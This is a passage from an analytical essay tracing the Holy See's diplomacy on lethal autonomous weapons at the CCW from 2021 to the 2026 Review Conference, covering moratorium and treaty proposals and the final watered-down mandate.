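The principle about compliance reflects the main objection to a ban in these years. If a machine can tell a tank from a school bus more reliably than a tired gunner can, banning it will lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made this argument in papers to the expert group. India, in a working paper, accepted that the technology raised legitimate legal and ethical concerns but held that it "could potentially improve compliance" with IHL. Supporters of the technology also point out, in Mauri's summary, that a machine may process more information than a person and have a better picture of its surroundings.

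The Holy See had two replies. The practical one is clearest in its statement to the experts on 3 August 2021, which Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) reported. The Holy See warned that a weapon that learns from a limited set of examples can pick up an unnoticed bias and then misidentify its targets. A weapon that reprograms itself is somewhat unpredictable, and might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants if that were the most efficient way to achieve its goal. The Holy See was especially worried about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones flying over cities without direct human supervision.

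Machines can fail in these ways, but people also hit the wrong targets, so the objection depends on whether machines do so more often. The statement, as Catholic Review reported it, does not make this comparison. Mauri calls this type of argument "inevitably temporary" because it loses its force once machines perform at least as well as humans.

The Holy See's other reply would still hold if the machines improved. Mauri imagines a LAWS that kills an enemy soldier while obeying every rule, in a case where it is clear who is accountable. The Holy See would still object, because no person made a judgement about that particular soldier. In April 2018 it told the experts that a machine might treat acts as acceptable when the law allows them but morality and the public conscience forbid them. That August it cited the Martens Clause, the provision on humanity and public conscience that Mauri would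 later recommend as the objection's legal basis, and pointed out that the CCW's preamble contains it. In the 2021 statement it added that "the end does not justify the means".

This answers the objection, but it has a consequence that the Holy See does not discuss in its statements. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians, refusing them would mean accepting extra deaths so that a soldier, rather than a machine, made the decision to kill. The families of the dead might reasonably ask why preserving a soldier's moral judgement justified those deaths.

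Greater accuracy does not usually require removing the human operator, though, so the positions conflict less than they seem to. Software that recognises a school bus can warn an operator or call off a strike just as well as it can choose a target. India's claim was about emerging technologies in general, and it could be true of weapons that the Holy See would accept.

A military has to choose between accuracy and human judgement when there is no time to consult a person or the enemy has jammed the radio link. On Mauri's reading, the Holy See counts even a supervised weapon as autonomous if it acts too fast for the supervisor to react. The most familiar example is defence against incoming missiles, but the Holy See is mainly concerned with attacks on people. It would have to maintain its objection to a weapon that finds and attacks people too fast for supervision, or while out of contact,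 even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a person would.

### December 2021: a treaty, a moratorium and an organisation for AI

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2021. Its last session, held the week before the Sixth Review Conference, ended without agreement on a way forward. Jurkovič had left Geneva in June, so Monsignor John Putzer spoke for the Holy See as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission when it has no head. Putzer criticised rising military spending on 14 December, as Vatican News' *Holy See ever rising military expenditure is scandalous* (2021) reported, and spoke about LAWS the next day.

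The Holy See also submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. UNODA lists four working papers for the conference, and this is the only one from a party to the convention with LAWS in its title. The title takes the phrase "normative and operational framework" from the 2019 mandate, which was a sensible tactic because it presented the Holy See's ethics as an answer to the question the parties had already agreed to ask. The Holy See was still citing the paper in a statement to the experts in August 2024.

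*Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) summarizes the speech in which Putzer set out the Holy See's position. His ethical premise was that only humans can see the results of their actions and understand how causes lead to effects, while a lethal autonomous weapons system could never "understand" what it was doing. He concluded that human supervision of weapons must be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent", and explained each term.

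Supervision is adequate if it preserves ethical principles and ensures that the weapon complies with IHL. It is meaningful if concern for the human person guides research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. Putzer cited the Martens Clause on this point. Supervision is consistent if the weapon can never contradict the main purpose or result that the human authority has set for its intervention.

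These are conditions that a weapon must meet, unlike the plain prohibition of 2018. They imply a ban on weapons that fail them and regulation of the rest, but they do not draw the line very sharply. The first two are too general to settle a hard case. The third is more concrete and would probably rule out a weapon that could rewrite its own goals. But a drone that a commander sends to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley does not contradict the commander's purpose when it selects a tank by itself, so it could pass this test and still be a LAWS on most definitions. The mission's 2016 paper was stricter, because its standard was human control in each particular attack.

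Putzer was much clearer about the form of the rules, saying that the Holy See wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument and, in the meantime, a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. None of the Holy See's earlier speeches at these meetings whose contents are known had explicitly asked for a binding instrument. The moratorium fits the 2018 warning about an arms race, since it would stop development during negotiations. Even Arkin, the roboticist who opposed a ban in 2014, had supported a moratorium. Within the CCW, however, a moratorium needed the same consensus as a treaty.

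The newest proposal was for an international organisation for artificial intelligence that would ensure all states could take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses and the common good. This wording is very close to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the same for nuclear energy. Under that treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections get access to civilian nuclear technology. The proposal therefore offered something to poorer states that feared controls on weapons would also cut them off from useful AI, and it addressed Jurkovič's worry about inequality.

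As Zengarini reports it, the proposal includes only the sharing half of the nuclear bargain, with no mention of inspectors or of a link between giving up LAWS and receiving help. Sharing is also a smaller reward than it was in the nuclear case, because so much AI research is already public. The CCW, which deals with the conduct of war, was an unlikely place to found such a body, and Tomasi had already told the parties in 2014 that the subject went beyond the scope of their convention.

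The conference agreed to none of this. It gave the experts ten days in 2022 to elaborate "possible measures", according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. The previous mandate had allowed twenty to thirty days over two years. Zengarini blames the slow progress on resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. Vatican News' *Geneva* (2021) reported that states had renewed a mandate "after no decision was agreed upon".

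## 2022 to 2026: a moratorium, a treaty and a conference that would not negotiate

### 2022 and 2023: a pause and a deadline

The Holy See spoke in the general debate on the first day of the November 2022 meeting. It did not speak in the later discussion of the expert group's report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022). No text of the speech has been found, so it is unclear whether the Holy See asked for anything on the mandate. The parties barely changed the mandate. In 2021 they had told the experts to consider proposals, and now they told them to "intensify the consideration" of proposals, still with a view to "possible measures".

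The Holy See's demands are easier to follow in its statements in New York in autumn 2023. That July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended that states conclude a binding instrument on LAWS by 2026. On 26 September Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's top diplomat, asked the General Assembly for a pause on these weapons long enough to negotiate an agreement (Peltz, 2023, *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*). His wording was "a moratorium on them pending the conclusion of negotiations" (CathNews, 2023). Two weeks later the Holy See's delegation welcomed the 2026 deadline in its *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023).

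That speech of 11 October 2023 is the Holy See's earliest known support for the deadline, which it supported again in two speeches in October 2024. Putzer had already called for a moratorium at the Review Conference of December 2021. Balestrero asked the experts for an immediate moratorium in August 2024, which the National Catholic Register correctly reported as a repeated call in *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

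The moratorium and the deadline work better together. If states can keep building LAWS while they negotiate, a government that is ahead gains from every year of delay. A moratorium would remove that gain, but without an end date it could last forever, and a government that opposed a ban would have no reason to accept it. Guterres's deadline put a limit on the pause.

When the Holy See welcomed the deadline, it quoted only Guterres's call to prohibit systems that "function without human control or oversight". Guterres also wanted restrictions on other autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalled asking three years earlier for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". The Holy See adopted the same combination of prohibitions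 and restrictions in 2026.

### The mandate of November 2023

The parties spent the first day of the November 2023 meeting arguing about observers. Russia wanted the Red Cross, UN agencies and campaigners to speak only in informal session and rejected every compromise, so the parties held the whole meeting informally. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists the Holy See among the delegations that supported negotiating a legally binding instrument. It attributes a preference for a CCW protocol to another group of states, the G15, but not to the Holy See, which may have been willing to accept a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

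The parties then wrote the new mandate behind closed doors. The main change was that the experts had to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" instead of "possible measures", which could mean anything from a treaty to a training course. They now had to draft content for an instrument, so a summary of everyone's opinions would no longer be enough.

The rest of the sentence contained concessions to each side. The experts were to take account of the convention's existing protocols, which are all binding. This suggested a treaty, but the phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be binding. The parties also kept "other possible measures" in the text for governments that did not want an instrument. They required consensus on both the elements and the report containing them, as the United Nations final report shows.

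Varella and Acheson thought the wording gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". They were right about negotiations, although too harsh about the drafting, since the experts did agree on a set of elements three years later. The Holy See had asked for a binding instrument, and the mandate allowed the experts to prepare for one without committing anybody to it.

### Two Novembers with no mandate to write

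A three-year mandate was in force, so the parties had no wording to settle in 2024 or 2025. The Holy See spoke on 14 November 2024 in the general exchange of views. It was not among the 25 speakers in that day's separate discussion of LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). Again, no text of its speech has surfaced. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) judged that the meeting ended "without notable progress".

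The 31-minute meeting of 2025 left no time for speeches. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) lists only the chair and the United States. Delegations could still submit papers, and 42 parties submitted one declaring that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. France, Germany and Pakistan were among them, and two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, associated themselves with the text. The United Nations' *Working paper* (2025) does not list the Holy See.

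This absence probably did not signal opposition. On 25 September the Holy See (2025) had declared in New York that it "strongly supports" an immediate moratorium and a legally binding instrument. The 42 parties' paper was the clearest show of support for negotiations before the Review Conference, but it asked for no moratorium and referred to "an instrument" without adding that it should be binding. The Holy See may have found the paper too weak, or it may not have joined in time.

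### An encyclical and an appeal

Pope Leo XIV gave the subject more prominence than it had ever had in the Church. In December 2025 he warned that political and military leaders were increasingly shedding responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. On 25 May 2026 he released his first encyclical (an authoritative letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica humanitas*, which was about artificial intelligence. In it he wrote that nobody may leave a decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and that it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). He also wanted a shared international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians, according to *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a guide from the United States Conference of Catholic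 Bishops (USCCB).

The word "opaque" covers more than the Geneva talks do. If a program recommends a house as a target and an officer approves the strike without being able to tell why the program chose it, the weapon is probably not a LAWS, because a human has intervened. But the process is opaque, so Leo's sentence seems to rule it out.

On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the Review Conference, Leo wrote on X that AI must be "disarmed" and urged the governments due to meet in Geneva to move towards banning LAWS. He said that a reliable system that serves people was better than a more powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Guterres and Spoljaric had already described the conference as "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a treaty. They warned that machines would soon be choosing human targets on their own, which they called a "moral red line".

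### The working paper of 2026

The Holy See set out its own position in a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. According to Catholic Culture, the paper has four parts: an introduction, a section on the ethical demands of human dignity, one on the need for "effective and self-aware human agency", and one on what states should do next. The adjectives "effective" and "self-aware" are taken from Leo.

The Holy See started from the experts' September report and argued that it was time to turn what the experts had learned into concrete rules, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). It said AI had made war faster and more impersonal, reduced victims to data and separated those who decide from the human cost, according to Payne's summary in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (2026).

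In 2018 Jurkovič warned that LAWS could change the nature of warfare. The 2026 paper says autonomous weapons have already changed it profoundly, which is probably premature. ABC News reported that week that even campaigners said drones able to strike on their own had appeared only in some conflicts and were not yet widespread.

The Holy See's central argument was that the law of war cannot work without virtues that are unique to humans and irreplaceable. It argued that these virtues are needed both for distinction, which means telling civilians from combatants, and for proportionality, which means not attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. In its view, a machine can only calculate, while moral judgement also involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising other people as persons.

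The Holy See's mission had already made this argument about proportionality in 2016. The argument is stronger for some cases of distinction than for others. Software may well recognise a tank, which requires no virtue. Recognising that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender is much harder, because it depends on what the soldier intends.

The paper also warns that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could set off a rapid escalation that nobody can control. For example, one side's system might move to protect itself, the other side's system might classify the move as an attack, and each might then respond to the other faster than any officer could intervene. Neither army can rule this out by testing, because neither will share its software with the other.

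This argument should interest governments unmoved by Catholic ethics, since it concerns their control over their own forces. It also applies to machines that fight only other machines, so it supports a pause on all LAWS, not just those that attack people.

### Two levels of rules

The Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS while states negotiated a binding instrument. The instrument would prohibit systems that "target human beings" and those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", and would regulate the rest.

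The division fits the argument about virtues. If only a person can weigh a human life, a machine may act alone only where no life is at stake, for example against an unmanned drone over open sea. The second half of the ban is much stricter than existing law, which permits accidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive. The Holy See would permit no foreseeable "human" casualties, a term that would include soldiers.

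It is unclear, though, whether a drone that hunts tanks "targets human beings", because it is aimed at a vehicle but does not kill the crew by accident. The same kind of drone could have passed Putzer's test of consistent supervision in 2021. An army that wanted to keep it would certainly argue for the narrow reading, that it targets only the vehicle.

In 2018 Jurkovič called for a ban on LAWS, with no second level of systems that would stay legal. The 2026 demand is formally narrower, because a treaty would leave some LAWS legal, but it mostly makes the old demand more specific. Jurkovič was concerned with decisions to injure or kill, while the experts' 2026 description of LAWS also includes weapons that only destroy objects. Banning everything in that description could have outlawed missile defences that armies already rely on. The real concession is on the borderline case of weapons aimed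 at crewed vehicles, and the moratorium would cover even those until a treaty was ready.

The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation. InfoVaticana describes this as a body to supervise the development of such systems, which would go beyond the technology sharing Putzer had emphasised. The paper kept to humanitarian law and avoided the question of whether war can be just, although Cardinal Michael Czerny claimed that week that Leo considered just war theory outdated. Avoiding the question was sensible, because a dispute about whether states may defend themselves would have lost the Holy See allies.

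InfoVaticana, Payne and Catholic Culture all report the paper, but none mentions a speech, so it is unclear whether the delegation also spoke. Payne dates the paper to 19 November, the fourth day of the conference. If the other parties first saw it that day, it came too late to shape the main proposals, but delegations sometimes circulate a text before it appears as a UN document.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

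The experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week as "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what LAWS are, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute.

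The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. They did not recommend negotiations, so the parties had to decide in November whether to negotiate.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), about a dozen states supported a plan with a one-year deadline, which seems to have been this proposal, while a clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold's account of the final days is the most detailed, but he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

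The conference started badly. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, 16 November. By Thursday evening the important parts of the 2028 proposal were all in square brackets, the diplomats' sign for words without agreement. Løvold describes how the text then changed:

| When | The task in the draft |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
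| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

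The states that wanted a treaty had given up on a binding protocol by two in the morning. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The last change also removed the two levels of rules that the Holy See wanted. None of the drafts that Løvold describes includes a moratorium. The parties adopted the text on 21 November, with 2028 as the target date.

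### Why Russia and the United States resisted

Russia had explained its position at the preparatory meeting in September. It held that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions or prohibitions. It also expected LAWS to reduce the harm of war. It agreed that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose what form that takes. It called discussion in any other forum counterproductive.

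In 2015 Russia called formal talks premature because no such weapons existed. By 2026 it was describing the weapons' advantages, but it still opposed new rules. In the corridors, delegates repeated a simpler explanation for this opposition, that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions allowing him to accept any negotiations. Letting each state define human control for itself would leave the Holy See's main concern unanswered, because a government could decide that writing the target list beforehand was enough control.

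The United States had argued in earlier years that existing law was enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The Associated Press gave a less principled motive for both countries, saying that they are developing AI weapons and want more freedom to do so. Løvold's headline blames them equally, and he describes both as gradually weakening the text before Friday. But every specific objection he reports from the final night came from Russia, so his account is stronger evidence against Russia than against the United States.

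### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as a disappointment, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

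Nakamitsu has a point about the text, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and sets a date. The word "elaborate" doesn't exclude a treaty either. A 2019 General Assembly resolution, sponsored by Russia, used it to set up the committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The parties to the CCW have agreed to write something by 2028, but they have not agreed whether it will be binding, which is the question the Holy See and the campaigners cared about most. Russia or the United States can still block an answer they dislike.
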